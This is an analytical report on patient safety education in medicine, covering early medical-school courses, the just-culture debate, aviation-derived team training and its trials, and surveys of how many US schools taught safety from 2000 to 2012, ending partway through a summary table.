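Even the first remedy needs someone to scan the wristband, and staff find ways around equipment that slows them down. Chassin and Becher also hoped to adapt airlines' team training. They rejected punishment because no single error had caused the event, and they saw no reason to expect that disciplining anyone would make another such event less likely.

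### Three courses and their results

*Teaching medical students about medical errors and patient safety* (Halbach and Sullivan, 2005) describes an early course for medical students, a required four-hour session in the third year, when students begin to work with patients. The students did some reading, discussed errors, and had videotaped encounters with standardized patients, people trained to play a patient's part. Halbach and Sullivan surveyed the students before and after the session. The students found it useful and reported greater awareness of the subject.

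Such a survey can show that students accept a topic as part of a doctor's work, which was worth knowing when many of their teachers didn't accept it. It doesn't measure whether a student who later sees an error will report it. Third-year students also learn about errors by being in a hospital, so their awareness might have risen somewhat without the course.

The Wake Forest School of Medicine in North Carolina built a full day around a root cause analysis. Strowd, Grant and colleagues (2020) reported in *Safety in Numbers* that up to 240 students a year took part. Students training as doctors, physician assistants or nurse anesthetists worked in mixed groups of 10 to 12, and each group investigated the death of a real patient. They chose which staff members to "interview", and one student read the transcript aloud. They also had photographs of the radiology suite and of the place where the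 hospital stored oxygen tanks. By lunchtime each group had identified three or four system errors. In the afternoon the groups proposed corrective actions to a panel that included the hospital's chief executive. The hospital adopted one of these actions, a "trip slip" that the nurse and the transporter both sign before a patient leaves the floor.

The measured gains in knowledge were small. The share of students who could identify the purpose of a root cause analysis rose from 76 percent before the workshop to 82 percent after it. Only 148 of the 240 students completed both surveys, so the difference amounts to about nine people. The abstract reports a 53 percent improvement in "knowledge and attitudes" over the school's earlier online course, but the results section describes the same figure as an improvement in how much students liked the teaching. The trip slip is better evidence that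 students learned something, although it came from one group out of about twenty.

Strowd and colleagues chose a case with mainly systemic causes and asked instructors to steer students away from errors in medical decisions, though such errors had probably contributed to the death. This is reasonable for a first exercise, but students who see only such cases may learn which answer the teacher wants without learning to judge how much an individual contributed.

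The Aga Khan University in Karachi gave its students much more time, in a course of four and a half days adapted from one at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Students attended lectures on human factors and safety culture, analyzed cases, and practiced reporting concerns and resolving conflicts through role-play. Ayub, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring medical and nursing students' perceptions about a patient safety course*, analyzed reflections that 577 of the 641 students wrote on the last day. Most had known little about how often errors happen or how serious they can be. One medical student had always assumed that errors came from "staff incompetency or lack of care". Another wrote after the course that health workers should try to commit "zero errors", which is very close to the perfectibility model. But the student also wanted a system that made errors less likely.

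Only 28.3 percent of the medical students mentioned systems thinking or a blame-free approach, despite the course's emphasis on these ideas. But the question was open-ended, and a student could accept the ideas without writing about them. Students also had reason to be polite, since they were writing for their own teachers and one of the two researchers who coded the answers had helped run the course.

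### Carelessness and just culture

In *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules*, Wachter (2009), himself part of the safety movement, objected that blaming the system for every error always gives careless doctors an excuse. At most hospitals, he wrote, staff cleaned their hands between 30 and 70 percent of the times they should. Administrators invariably told him that they were trying to fix the system, though by then there were dispensers of alcohol gel every few feet. His own hospital would suspend him for not signing his discharge notes, but would do nothing if he didn't clean his hands for five years.

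Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, discussed a case that makes a good companion to the Morris case. A 36-year-old man struck his head playing basketball and grew steadily worse in a rural hospital that had no brain scanner. A neurologist at the regional center twice refused to accept him. After another doctor there accepted him, the neurologist was told one night that the man was deteriorating and said he would see him in the morning. By morning the man had died of a stroke from a torn artery. The system had failed him in several ways, and a doctor had also misread his scan. But Wachter thought the neurologist's refusal to come in looked like a personal failing, and it is hard to disagree.

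The people who brought systems thinking into medicine still believed that individuals should be held accountable. Leape wrote in 1994 that hospitals also needed ways to identify and correct incompetent or impaired doctors. The Institute of Medicine committee insisted in its summary that people "must still be vigilant and held responsible for their actions". In a 1997 book, Reason had rejected a "no-blame" culture as neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that a small proportion of unsafe acts deserve severe sanctions and that workers lose faith in a system that forgives everything. He proposed a just culture, in which people trust the organization enough to report their errors and also know which conduct it will punish.

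Wachter gave two reasons why "no blame" caught on anyway. It was largely correct, because most errors are made by good people trying hard. It was also expedient, because American doctors associated the word "error" with lawsuits and would not otherwise have joined in. Peter Pronovost, an anesthesiologist at Johns Hopkins, said in Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009) that the approach had gone "a long way to encourage the disclosure of medical errors".

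David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, turned just culture into a procedure that managers could use. He distinguished human error, which is inadvertent, from at-risk behavior, in which someone takes a shortcut without seeing the danger, and reckless behavior, in which someone consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under his procedure, only reckless behavior deserves blame. Other versions add a substitution test of whether people with similar training would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances.

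The Morris case shows a weakness in the substitution test. If a whole department has stopped checking names, any colleague would have done the same, so everyone passes. The test serves its purpose of protecting individuals from unfair punishment, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether its normal practice is acceptable.

*Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) proposed penalties for people who repeatedly ignore a safety practice, but only under six conditions. The problem must be important, and strong evidence must show that the practice reduces harm. Clinicians must have learned about the practice and the evidence for it. The hospital must have made it easy to comply and dealt with unintended consequences, told doctors what it will hold them accountable for, and set up a fair audit. Hand washing met these conditions in many hospitals,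 but the errors in the Morris case did not, because the hospital had no protocol for checking patients' identities.

Their proposal was therefore narrower than a return to blame, because it required a hospital to fix the system before punishing anyone. They also warned that if doctors did not police themselves, legislators and regulators would do it more crudely. Their weakest claim was that penalties would save lives, because they had no example to support it. Wachter admitted that neither of them had found a hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitual violations.

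### How far blame persists

Wachter noticed that some hospitals disciplined nurses for reckless behavior but never disciplined doctors. He attributed the double standard to money. Most American doctors at the time were self-employed and could take their patients elsewhere, while nurses were employees.

The best-known recent case is that of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. In December 2017 she gave a 75-year-old patient vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, instead of the sedative Versed. She had overridden a safeguard on the electronic medicine cabinet and missed several warnings. The patient died. Vaught reported her error at once, but the hospital did not report it to the state as it should have. She said that nurses there routinely overrode the cabinet because of problems with a new computer system.

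Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of that charge but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Recklessness in Tennessee law, as in Marx's scheme, means consciously disregarding a risk, so the jury convicted her without finding the state of mind that Marx thought necessary for blame. The American Nurses Association warned that such prosecutions would discourage people from reporting errors. In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal prosecution for errors, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Nursing students are likely to hear about the conviction whatever their lecturers tell them about learning from mistakes, though one case doesn't show how hospitals usually respond to errors.

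*Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct* compared the responses to malpractice claims about Sweden's telephone health advice service from 2003 to 2010 with those from 2011 to 2018, after a new patient safety law. Organizational faults had contributed to the errors in both periods, but the measures taken were still aimed mainly at staff, such as having nurses listen to recordings of their own calls.

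Students also tend to blame individuals. The Wake Forest instructors had warned one another that students would look for a person to blame, and they reported that the students did so at first and needed help to see anything else. At the Aga Khan University, only 8.1 percent of the nursing students wrote about systems thinking or a blame-free approach, less than a third of the share among medical students. The nursing students were more than twice as likely as the medical students to write about the need to be careful and vigilant. Ayub and colleagues suggested that this partly reflected differences in power, because senior doctors run most hospitals in such countries and nurses are more exposed to punishment. They also noted that nursing courses concentrate on practical skills.

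## Aviation training brought into medicine

Knowing why people keep quiet about errors does not teach students to speak up. To teach that, hospitals and medical schools borrowed a course from the airlines, which by 1999 had spent almost twenty years training junior pilots to question their captains.

### The comparison with the airlines

The Institute of Medicine committee wrote in its summary that health care was "a decade or more behind" other high-risk industries in its attention to basic safety. It noted that nobody had died in commercial aviation in the United States in 1998, while preventable injuries affected 3 to 4 percent of hospital patients.

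This comparison sets deaths against injuries, many of which healed quickly. The 3 to 4 percent also looks like a mistake, because it matches the rate of all adverse events in the two record reviews, preventable or not. By the committee's figures, only about 1.5 to 2.1 percent of patients had a preventable adverse event. The year chosen made the airlines look safer, too. The EgyptAir crash came a month before the report, though a count of American carriers would have left it out. As in the comparison with road deaths, the patients were much sicker to begin with.

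The long-term trend gave the committee better evidence. Between 1990 and 1994, the fatality rate of American airlines was less than a third of the mid-century rate, which the committee credited to the industry's work on safe systems since the Second World War. But the first full American course in teamwork for pilots began only in 1981, so much of the improvement probably came from better aircraft, engines and navigation.

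Doctors had other reasons to admire the airlines. Thomas (2006), in *Aviation Safety Methods*, described an Air France jet that crashed on landing in Toronto in August 2005. The crew got more than 300 people out in under two minutes, and the plane burst into flames several minutes later. Thomas, a physician at the University of Texas, doubted he could evacuate 30 patients from his waiting room as fast. He saw real similarities between medicine and aviation, since both depend on trained professionals who use technology in teams while the risk changes from moment to moment. He also thought superficial similarities and the hope of a quick solution had helped win hospitals over to aviation's methods. *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of the subject in Britain, describes the same turn toward aviation there around 2000.

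### How the airlines came to teach teamwork

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, and 583 people died. One captain had begun his takeoff without clearance and had dismissed his flight engineer's doubt about whether the runway was clear. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Federal investigators faulted the captain for not accepting input from his juniors and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough.

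NASA had been studying the causes of air accidents, and in 1979 it held an industry workshop called Resource Management on the Flightdeck. According to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999), NASA's researchers traced the human error in most crashes to poor communication, decision making and leadership. The Flight Safety Foundation lists the Tenerife collision among the workshop's examples. The participants used the term "cockpit resource management" for training that would reduce pilot error by making better use of the people on the flight deck.

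United started the first full American program in 1981 and modeled it on a seminar for corporate managers. Pilots diagnosed their own leadership styles and played games. In one of the most popular, Lost on the Moon, each participant ranks salvaged supplies by their value for survival, the group agrees on a joint ranking, and the instructor scores both against an expert's answer. The group usually beats its average member, because one person knows that matches won't burn without oxygen and another knows that a compass is useless on the moon. The game was meant to show captains that their crews know things they don't. Some pilots could not see what this had to do with flying and called the course "charm school".

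Later versions of the training focused more on flight operations. Delta Air Lines' course, for example, covered briefings and ways to break a chain of errors. By then the training was called crew resource management, and in the early 1990s airlines extended it to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics. From 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration let airlines design their own pilot training if they taught crew resource management to every crew and had them practice in a full simulator.

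By the late 1990s Helmreich and colleagues, a team of psychologists at the University of Texas, thought that many pilots had lost sight of the training's purpose. When asked what it was for, crews typically answered that it helped them work together better and did not mention errors. Drawing on James Reason's work, Helmreich's group proposed to teach the course as error management. Suppose a pilot enters the wrong waypoint, a point on the route, into the flight computer, putting the aircraft on course to hit a mountain. A careful briefing on the approach, with both pilots verifying each entry, would probably prevent the error. If it didn't, a cross-check before the computer executes the command should catch it. If the aircraft has already turned, a crew that monitors its position and asks questions can still pull away in time. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural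 Transformation*, a review of the method's use in medicine, describes one later version, which added threat management.

Nobody could use the accident rate to show that the training worked, because crashes were too rare and the courses too varied. Helmreich's group instead relied on attitude surveys and on observers who watched crews during ordinary flights. Both showed improvement, at least where airlines added simulator practice and regular refreshers. But some of the change in attitudes faded within a few years even with refreshers, and a few pilots at every airline rejected the training. The courses also did not transfer well to other countries, especially those where juniors think it disrespectful to question a superior. This was a reason for concern about using them in teaching hospitals, where junior doctors may also be reluctant to question senior ones.

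### Courses for hospital teams

Helmreich made the case to doctors in *On error management* (BMJ, 2000), though he granted that operating theatres are not cockpits. The US Defense Department had used crew resource management in military aviation since the 1980s, and it sponsored a version for emergency departments called MedTeams. Anesthesiologists had been practicing for crises on simulators for about a decade. Obstetricians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston began working on safety after a serious adverse event in 2000 and developed a course with the Defense Department, according to APSF's *SOAP Panel Advocates Team Training in Obstetrics*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) piloted training for surgical teams in 2003 and made it mandatory across its surgical hospitals from January 2007.

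In November 2006 the Defense Department and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality released TeamSTEPPS, short for Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety. It is a complete course with slides, videos and instructor guides, and any hospital or school can use it for free. It covers communication, leadership, mutual support, and situation monitoring (keeping track of the patient, one's colleagues and the surroundings). The agency issued a third version in 2023.

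Most of these courses teach the same few habits. A briefing is a short meeting before the work starts, where the team goes over the patient, the plan and what might go wrong. In closed-loop communication, the person who receives a message repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. TeamSTEPPS provides set phrases for speaking up, so that a nervous junior does not have to invent them. She says first that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. If she gets no adequate answer, she raises the matter again, and then takes it to someone with more authority. A debriefing is a short meeting afterwards about what went well and what to change.

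An instructor could have students practice all four habits on the case of Joan Morris, who underwent another patient's heart procedure. Students would play the staff and act out the morning as it happened, then replay four scenes using the habits.

| Habit | What happened | The replay |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop communication | At 6:15 the laboratory nurse asked for "patient Morrison" and heard that she had moved to oncology | The caller gives a full name and date of birth, and the person who answers reads both back from the chart |
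| Speaking up | At 7:30 the neurosurgery resident asked why "my patient" was there, and left | He names Joan Morris, says he is concerned that nobody told him of a heart study, and asks again until someone checks |
| Briefing | At 8:00 the fellow started while the cardiologist sat where he couldn't see her face | The whole team gathers at the table, asks the patient who she is, and states the procedure and the reason for it |
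| Debriefing | The team stopped after a radiologist phoned | The staff ask why a missing consent form led them to obtain a signature and not to check the patient |

The replay also shows the limits of these habits. A read-back checks only what the caller said, so repeating "Morrison" would have changed nothing. The phrases for speaking up help only someone who already has a doubt. Morris's own nurse had a reluctant patient and no order in the chart, but she took neither as a sign of danger, so she would not have said she was concerned.

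### Did the training make patients safer?

The largest test took place in the veterans' hospitals. At each hospital, surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians prepared for two months, then took a one-day course together while the operating rooms were closed. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to use checklists for briefings and debriefings. Trainers then coached them by phone every quarter for a year. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had joined the program with 34 that had not yet joined, using data from 182,409 operations.

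Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 percent in the trained hospitals and by 7 percent in the others, and the smaller fall could easily have been due to chance. After adjustment for patients' risk, the trained hospitals started at 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the untrained ones at 15, and both finished at 14. The trained hospitals' larger improvement may partly reflect their worse starting point, since hospitals tend to do better after an unusually bad year whatever they do.

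Neily and colleagues dealt with this by comparing hospitals that started with similar death rates and other characteristics. They still found that the decline was about 50 percent greater in the trained group. Deaths also fell by 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital spent in the program. Staff could name problems that briefings had caught, such as a patient on blood thinners, another who needed a heart assessment before surgery, and a missing implant. Catching problems like these is a plausible way for briefings to save lives.

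However, the VA did not train hospitals in random order. It scheduled them partly by how ready their regional directors thought they were, and a hospital that is ready for training may already be improving. The follow-up year for 32 of the trained hospitals was 2008, but the figures for the untrained hospitals ran only from 2006 to 2007, so anything else that made surgery safer in 2008 would make the program look more effective. All but one of the researchers worked for the VA's patient safety center, which ran the training.

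An earlier randomized trial had less encouraging results. In *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care*, Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned seven labor wards to a course adapted from MedTeams and eight others to a control group. Instructors from the seven hospitals learned the course and taught it to their colleagues, and 1,307 people took part. The trial covered 28,536 deliveries, and its main outcome was the share with at least one of ten adverse outcomes, from a severe tear to the mother's death.

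After the training, 8.3 percent of deliveries in the trained hospitals had an adverse outcome, compared with 7.2 percent in the others, but the difference was not significant. One of eleven measures of speed improved. Trained hospitals took 21.2 minutes from the decision to perform an immediate cesarean to the first incision, compared with 33.3 minutes in the others. Nielsen and colleagues warned that with so many tests, one could look significant by chance. If the eleven tests were independent, the probability of at least one doing so would be about 43 percent. The researchers still thought the improvement might be real because the trained hospitals had set up standing teams for emergencies.

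| | Veterans' hospitals | Labor wards |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 74 trained, 34 not yet trained | 7 trained, 8 untrained |
| Choice of hospitals | By schedule and readiness | At random |
| Training | Two months' preparation, one day together, a year of coaching | About four hours, taught by colleagues |
| Time allowed for an effect | Up to a year | Five months |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days | Any of ten adverse outcomes |
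| Result | Deaths down 18% and 7% | 8.3% and 7.2% of deliveries, not significant |

The labor-ward trial also provided much less information than its number of deliveries suggests. Women in the same hospital share the same staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and each additional woman from that hospital adds less information. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of patients by 1 + (n − 1) × ICC, where n is the average number of patients per hospital and ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. The trial counted 20,863 deliveries after the training, or about 1,391 per hospital, and its ICC was 0.015. The divisor is therefore about 22, so the deliveries provide roughly as much information as 950 unrelated ones.

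The confidence interval ran from 5.6 percentage points worse with training to 3.2 points better. An 18 percent reduction, like the one in the veterans' hospitals, would have been about 1.3 points, well inside that interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The trial was too small to detect an effect of the size the VA reported, and the VA study's design could not prove the effect was real.

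The amount of training may matter as well. At Beth Israel Deaconess, which coordinated the trial but was not part of the comparison, the obstetricians found that adverse outcomes took 9 to 12 months to decline. PSNet, the agency's patient safety site, reports that fewer and less severe adverse events and fewer malpractice claims followed the hospital's program. That was a before-and-after result from a hospital committed to team training. Several of the trial's researchers had a financial interest in team training, which makes the trial's negative result more credible, since they had reason to hope for a better one.

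*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a more recent systematic review, found only three studies that measured deaths after team training. One was the VA study, whose result the review misreports as a fall of almost 50 percent. In another, by Forse and colleagues, mortality fell from 2.7 to 1 percent but had risen to 1.5 percent a year later. The third, by Duclos and colleagues, randomized groups of patients, and mortality fell in both arms with no significant difference between them. The reviewers blamed flaws in the trial's method, including inadequate blinding. They may be right, but it is hard to blind a trial when the treatment is a course that staff attend, so the same criticism would apply to most trials of team training.

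The evidence that training changes how teams behave is stronger. *Safety in Healthcare*, another review, cites a meta-analysis that found a positive effect of crew resource management on teamwork in health care. Behavior is also easier to study than deaths. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome*, Morgan, Hadi and colleagues (2015) used trained observers to watch 72 complete operations in three British operating theatres, two of which had received a one-day course. That is enough to learn a good deal about teamwork, but at the death rate in the veterans' hospitals, 72 operations would include only about one death, too few to show whether training saves lives. Surveys are easier still. *A human factors intervention in a hospital* describes a test of TeamSTEPPS on one Norwegian surgical ward, where staff filled in questionnaires before the training and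 6 and 12 months after it. The researchers chose the ward partly because its leaders were willing, and the questionnaires can show only whether staff think they work together better.

### How far the comparison holds

In January 2011 two doctors who fly gave opposite answers in the BMJ to the question of whether medicine had gone too far in borrowing from aviation. Rogers (2011), an anesthetist and flying instructor in Bristol, argued in *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation* that it had. Rogers pointed out that airlines standardize their equipment, and that pilots fly only the aircraft they have trained on and don't fly if the weather or the runway falls short of a fixed standard. Patients, by contrast, vary in build, disease and behavior, and a surgeon may have to operate on someone who is already dying.

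Rogers's most practical objection concerned checklists. On a flight deck, one pilot reads out an item and the other responds, and standard procedures define both roles so well that two strangers can fly together. An operating room has more people, with different skills, who come and go. Rogers noted that the person reading the list often answers the questions too, so nobody else checks the answers. He also thought hospitals had confused the checklist, a quick verification, with the briefing, a discussion of what might go wrong. The veterans' hospitals combined the two deliberately, and if their results are real, combining them did little harm.

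Gaba (2011), of Stanford University, replied in a paper with the same title that borrowing from aviation had not gone too far. He argued that it works best where patients are very sick and their condition changes quickly, and where staff must diagnose and treat at the same time using a lot of technology, as in anesthesia, intensive care, emergency medicine, surgery and neonatal care. In 2006, Thomas had similarly expected simulator training to suit operating rooms and resuscitations better than clinics or general wards.

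The two doctors were partly talking about different things. Rogers's argument is strong against copying procedures that depend on standard equipment and fixed roles, but weaker against briefings and read-backs, which don't require patients to be alike. If every patient is different, a team has more reason to discuss each one before it starts. *Counterheroism, Common Knowledge, and Ergonomics* (Lewis, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2011) sorted aviation's safety measures into types and offered an economic framework for judging which were worth a hospital's money, a more useful approach than accepting or rejecting them all.

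Critics also point out that pilots, unlike surgeons, share the danger faced by the people in their care. Pilots have a strong reason to report a hazard because they may die if they hide it. But the captains at Tenerife and Portland also had their own lives at stake, and they still did not listen to their crews. Shared danger may help explain why pilots eventually accepted the training, but it was not a substitute for the training.

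Protection for people who report errors is probably the more important difference. American pilots can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which operates independently of the Federal Aviation Administration and has no power to punish. The administration generally waives penalties for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. A similar program at American Airlines received nearly 6,000 reports in two years. Doctors and nurses have no equivalent immunity, and the 2005 federal law on safety reports mainly keeps them out of lawsuits. Thomas added that no study had clearly shown that reporting systems reduce harm in hospitals, and that some hospitals received more reports than they could analyze.

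Medicine in the United States also has no counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, or to the Federal Aviation Administration. According to *Aviation and healthcare* (2015), the British government set up a patient safety investigation service modeled on the one that investigates air accidents.

Thomas noticed that everyone in a cockpit is a pilot, while the most junior person in an operating room may be a student. For medical schools, this is the most awkward difference between the two settings. He asked when it is useful for a student to question a surgeon's decision. A student can see that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong leg, but she usually can't judge whether he has chosen the right operation. Thomas also doubted that a one-day course could permanently change anyone's behavior. The VA and labor-ward studies trained staff who already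 worked together, and the veterans' hospitals coached theirs for a year. A student in a clerkship joins a team for a few weeks, and the surgeon she may have to interrupt probably didn't train with her.

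## How many medical schools taught patient safety, and when

Because the LCME did not require medical schools to teach patient safety, each school decided for itself. Researchers, accreditors and campaigners measured how many schools taught it several times between 2000 and 2012, but they asked different people different questions. Their figures for 2006 to 2008 range from a tenth of schools to two-thirds. The clearest trend comes from directors of internal medicine clerkships, who answered much the same question twice. A quarter of them reported a safety curriculum at their school in 2006, and a little under half did in 2012.

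### A baseline from the spring of 2000

In the spring of 2000, less than six months after the report's release, a research center at Georgetown University surveyed 79 American internal medicine clerkships about their teaching on adverse drug events, which are injuries from medicines. Internal medicine was a sensible place to look because students spent an average of 12 weeks there, more than in any other required clerkship. Only 16 percent of the programs, or about 13, included formal lectures on the subject, according to *Very Few Students in American Medical Schools Receive Training* (2001), a press release from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which sponsored the survey.

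Half of the American public had followed the news of *To Err Is Human* closely, but a few months later 35 percent of the clerkship directors had little or no familiarity with the report, according to a trade newsletter's summary, *Limited curriculum for adverse drug events* (2001). After reading a short description of it, 83 percent said that doctors needed more training and surveillance to reduce drug injuries. Sixty-five percent said they would add one or two hours on the subject if somebody supplied slides or an online module, but only 41 percent would welcome an outside speaker.

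AHRQ's *Medical schools and residency programs should provide more training* reports that the same researchers also asked about residency and found that 64 percent of internal medicine residencies had formal lectures on adverse drug reactions. Fifty-three percent of medical schools had no clinical rotation that covered drug reactions or clinical pharmacology, and only 8 percent of the rotations that did exist were mandatory.

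The 16 percent figure is a poor guide to safety teaching in general, because drug injuries are only one part of patient safety and a school might have discussed surgical errors or reporting elsewhere. It is still the nearest thing to a baseline, since hardly any school could have planned and started a course in response to the report by then.

### The course database and the textbooks

Kane and colleagues, who had examined the 2007 residency requirements, also looked for safety in medical schools' own course descriptions, which the AAMC kept in a database called the Curriculum Management and Information Tool. They searched for "patient safety" in the entries for the class of 2008, then in those for each earlier class until they found no mentions.

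The earliest class with an entry was the class of 2004. The number of schools with entries rose every year after that, reaching 13 of 125 schools (10.4 percent) for the classes of 2007 and 2008. Further searches for "medication error", "human error" and "adverse event" turned up no more schools.

Students who graduated in 2004 after the usual four years entered in the fall of 2000 and were the first class to start medical school after the report. That fits the idea that the report prompted the teaching, but the database missed at least one earlier course. According to *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2011), a review of published courses, the session for third-year students that Halbach and Sullivan described began at New York Medical College in 2000–01. Most of the first students to take it would have graduated in 2002. The college either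 didn't enter the session in the database or entered it under another name.

The database could also lead to overcounting. Kane and colleagues looked more closely at the listed courses and found that many had no specific safety content under the Institute of Medicine's definition of safety as freedom from accidental injury due to medical care. The 13 schools were counted because they had used the search phrase, whatever they taught. Kane and colleagues acknowledged that schools might have submitted abbreviated descriptions or classified the topic differently. They still concluded that only 10.4 percent of schools formally offered any specific course on patient safety, but a keyword search cannot establish that.

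They also searched the tables of contents and indexes of 28 textbooks in nine specialties for terms such as "medical error" and "quality improvement". The latest editions dated from 2003 to 2007, and 15 of them (54 percent) had at least one of the terms. Ten devoted whole chapters to safety or quality, from 3 to 41 pages long. Every anesthesia and emergency medicine textbook covered the subject, and no neurology textbook did.

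Eleven of the 15 books cited *To Err Is Human*. These citations are better evidence of the report's influence than any of the course counts, because they show that the books' authors knew of the report and used it.

To see whether coverage had grown, Kane and colleagues found earlier editions of 12 of the 15 books. Half of those editions already covered safety. Several of them, such as the 2001 edition of *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, came out after the report, so this was not a clean before-and-after comparison. The researchers also looked for earlier editions only when the latest one mentioned safety, so they would have missed any book that had dropped the subject.

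In 2010 the Lucian Leape Institute called the profile of patient safety in medical students' textbooks "low to non-existent". That may be consistent with Kane and colleagues' figure of 54 percent, because they counted a book if a single keyword appeared, and their list included large works on critical care and anesthesia that few students would buy.

### Clerkship directors and schools, 2006 to 2008

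In 2006 the annual survey of internal medicine clerkship directors in the United States and Canada asked about patient safety. Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools*, reported that 83 of the 110 directors replied, and 25 percent of them, or about 21, said that their school had an "explicit" patient safety curriculum. Seventy-two percent thought that students should learn about safety during medical school, so most of the directors whose schools had no such curriculum must have agreed.

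All the schools with a curriculum used lectures and small groups, more often in the years before students started clinical work. The topics included reporting incidents, analyzing errors and writing clearer drug orders, along with clinical guidelines and national quality measures. The clerkship directors probably overlooked some teaching, since they may not have known what colleagues taught first-year students. American Medical News later described the 25 percent as schools with a "well-designed" curriculum, but the directors had reported only that a curriculum existed.

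The LCME got a much higher figure when it asked the schools. In its questionnaire for 2007–08, two-thirds of 126 schools, or about 84, reported that at least one required course included patient safety. A single lecture would have been enough for a school to answer yes, and the schools had some reason to overstate their coverage because the LCME accredits them.

David Nash, a dean at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia, had served on the Lucian Leape Institute's expert group. He told American Medical News that in four years the typical medical student got one day of real instruction from an expert in quality and safety. He gave no source, and may have been generalizing from Jefferson's own medical school, which gave its third-year students a one-day safety program in 2005.

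Most published courses of the period were short. Nie and colleagues screened 1,481 search results from 1980 to 2009 and found seven evaluated courses, five of them American. They reported a range of 4 to 30 hours, but their table includes a 90-minute session at Henry Ford Hospital. The longest course, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, was optional and had 18 students. The University of Missouri gave 92 second-year students about ten and a half hours, and New York Medical College gave 572 third-year students four hours each over three years. A school that offered any of the required courses could truthfully have answered yes to the LCME.

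### The survey of 2012 and what came after

The clerkship directors answered questions on safety again in 2012. Jain, Aiyer and colleagues (2020), in *A national assessment on patient safety curricula in undergraduate medical education*, reported that 99 directors replied, or 82 percent, and that 41 said their school taught a patient safety curriculum. They give the 41 as 45.6 percent, which means 90 of the 99 directors answered that question.

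The rise from 25 to 45.6 percent is larger than chance would normally produce in groups of this size. Some of it may come from the wording, because the 2006 result refers to an "explicit" curriculum and the 2012 result to one taught during medical school. Missing answers also make the 45.6 percent figure uncertain. The response rate implies that about 121 directors received the survey, so about 31 did not answer this question. The true share could be anywhere from 34 percent, if none of their schools had a curriculum, to 60 percent, if all of them did.

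Only 15 directors, 20 percent of those who answered, were satisfied with their students' competence in safety at the end of the clerkship.

This survey dates from 2012, but the *Journal of Patient Safety* put the article by Jain and colleagues online in November 2015 and printed it in March 2020. Anyone who goes by the printed date will place the result eight years too late. Beekman and colleagues (2019), writing about a safety curriculum for medical students, still relied on this survey for the number of schools.

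The Lucian Leape Institute's 2010 paper names 23 schools that had begun to make the changes it recommended. One of them, the Mayo School of Graduate Medical Education, trained residents, not medical students. At least nine of the 23 had sent someone to the group's meetings, so the list probably reflects what the members knew rather than a systematic search.

Students' experience at two of the listed schools suggests that the changes had not gone far. Caitlin Schaninger, about to graduate from the University of Chicago's medical school in 2010, told American Medical News that she could not think of any dedicated time when everyone had covered quality or safety. *Patient safety and quality improvement education* (Teigland, Blasiak and colleagues, 2013) reports a spring 2012 survey of students at the University of North Carolina, done to help the school design a curriculum. Of the 790 students,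 450 took part, and 79 percent of those who answered reported having come across patient safety, formally or informally. That figure could include students whose only exposure was seeing a surgeon make a mistake.

Since then the LCME has kept asking schools which topics they cover. From 2018–19 to 2020–21, according to the instruction quoted in the AAMC's *Curriculum Reports*, schools were to check each listed topic that at least one required course or clerkship included. This is essentially the 2007–08 question, and the answers don't show whether a school gave a topic one lecture or a whole curriculum. The AAMC now also runs a survey with the osteopathic schools' association. Curriculum deans and colleagues they authorize can see the results from 2023 onwards through a password-protected system, but the Lucian Leape Institute had wanted such results made public.

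More recent accounts describe individual schools. Henry, in *Med schools focus on quality improvement, patient safety*, an undated article for the American Medical Association, wrote that improvements in medical education "have not been dramatic". Emory University in Atlanta had just admitted its first class that would have safety activities in every year of medical school. East Carolina University had begun teaching how health systems work from the first week, but offered its enhanced training to no more than ten students a year.

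In October 2025, *Incorporating the Certified Professional in Patient Safety credential into undergraduate medical curriculum*, a summary from the *Journal of Osteopathic Medicine*, called for restructuring American medical education in almost the same words the Lucian Leape Institute had used in 2010. The repeated call shows that advocates were still dissatisfied, but it is weak evidence of how many schools had changed.

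The table lists the measurements in the order of the years they describe.

| Period measured | Source | Who answered, or what the researchers searched | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2000 | AHRQ | 79 US internal medicine clerkships | Are there formal lectures on adverse drug events? | 16% |
| Classes before 2004 | Kane and colleagues | AAMC course database | Does any school list "patient safety"? | None |
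| Editions of 2003–2007 | Kane and colleagues | 28 textbooks | Is there a safety keyword in the contents or index? | 54% |
| 2006 | Alper and colleagues | 83 clerkship directors, US and Canada | Does the school have an explicit safety curriculum? | 25% |
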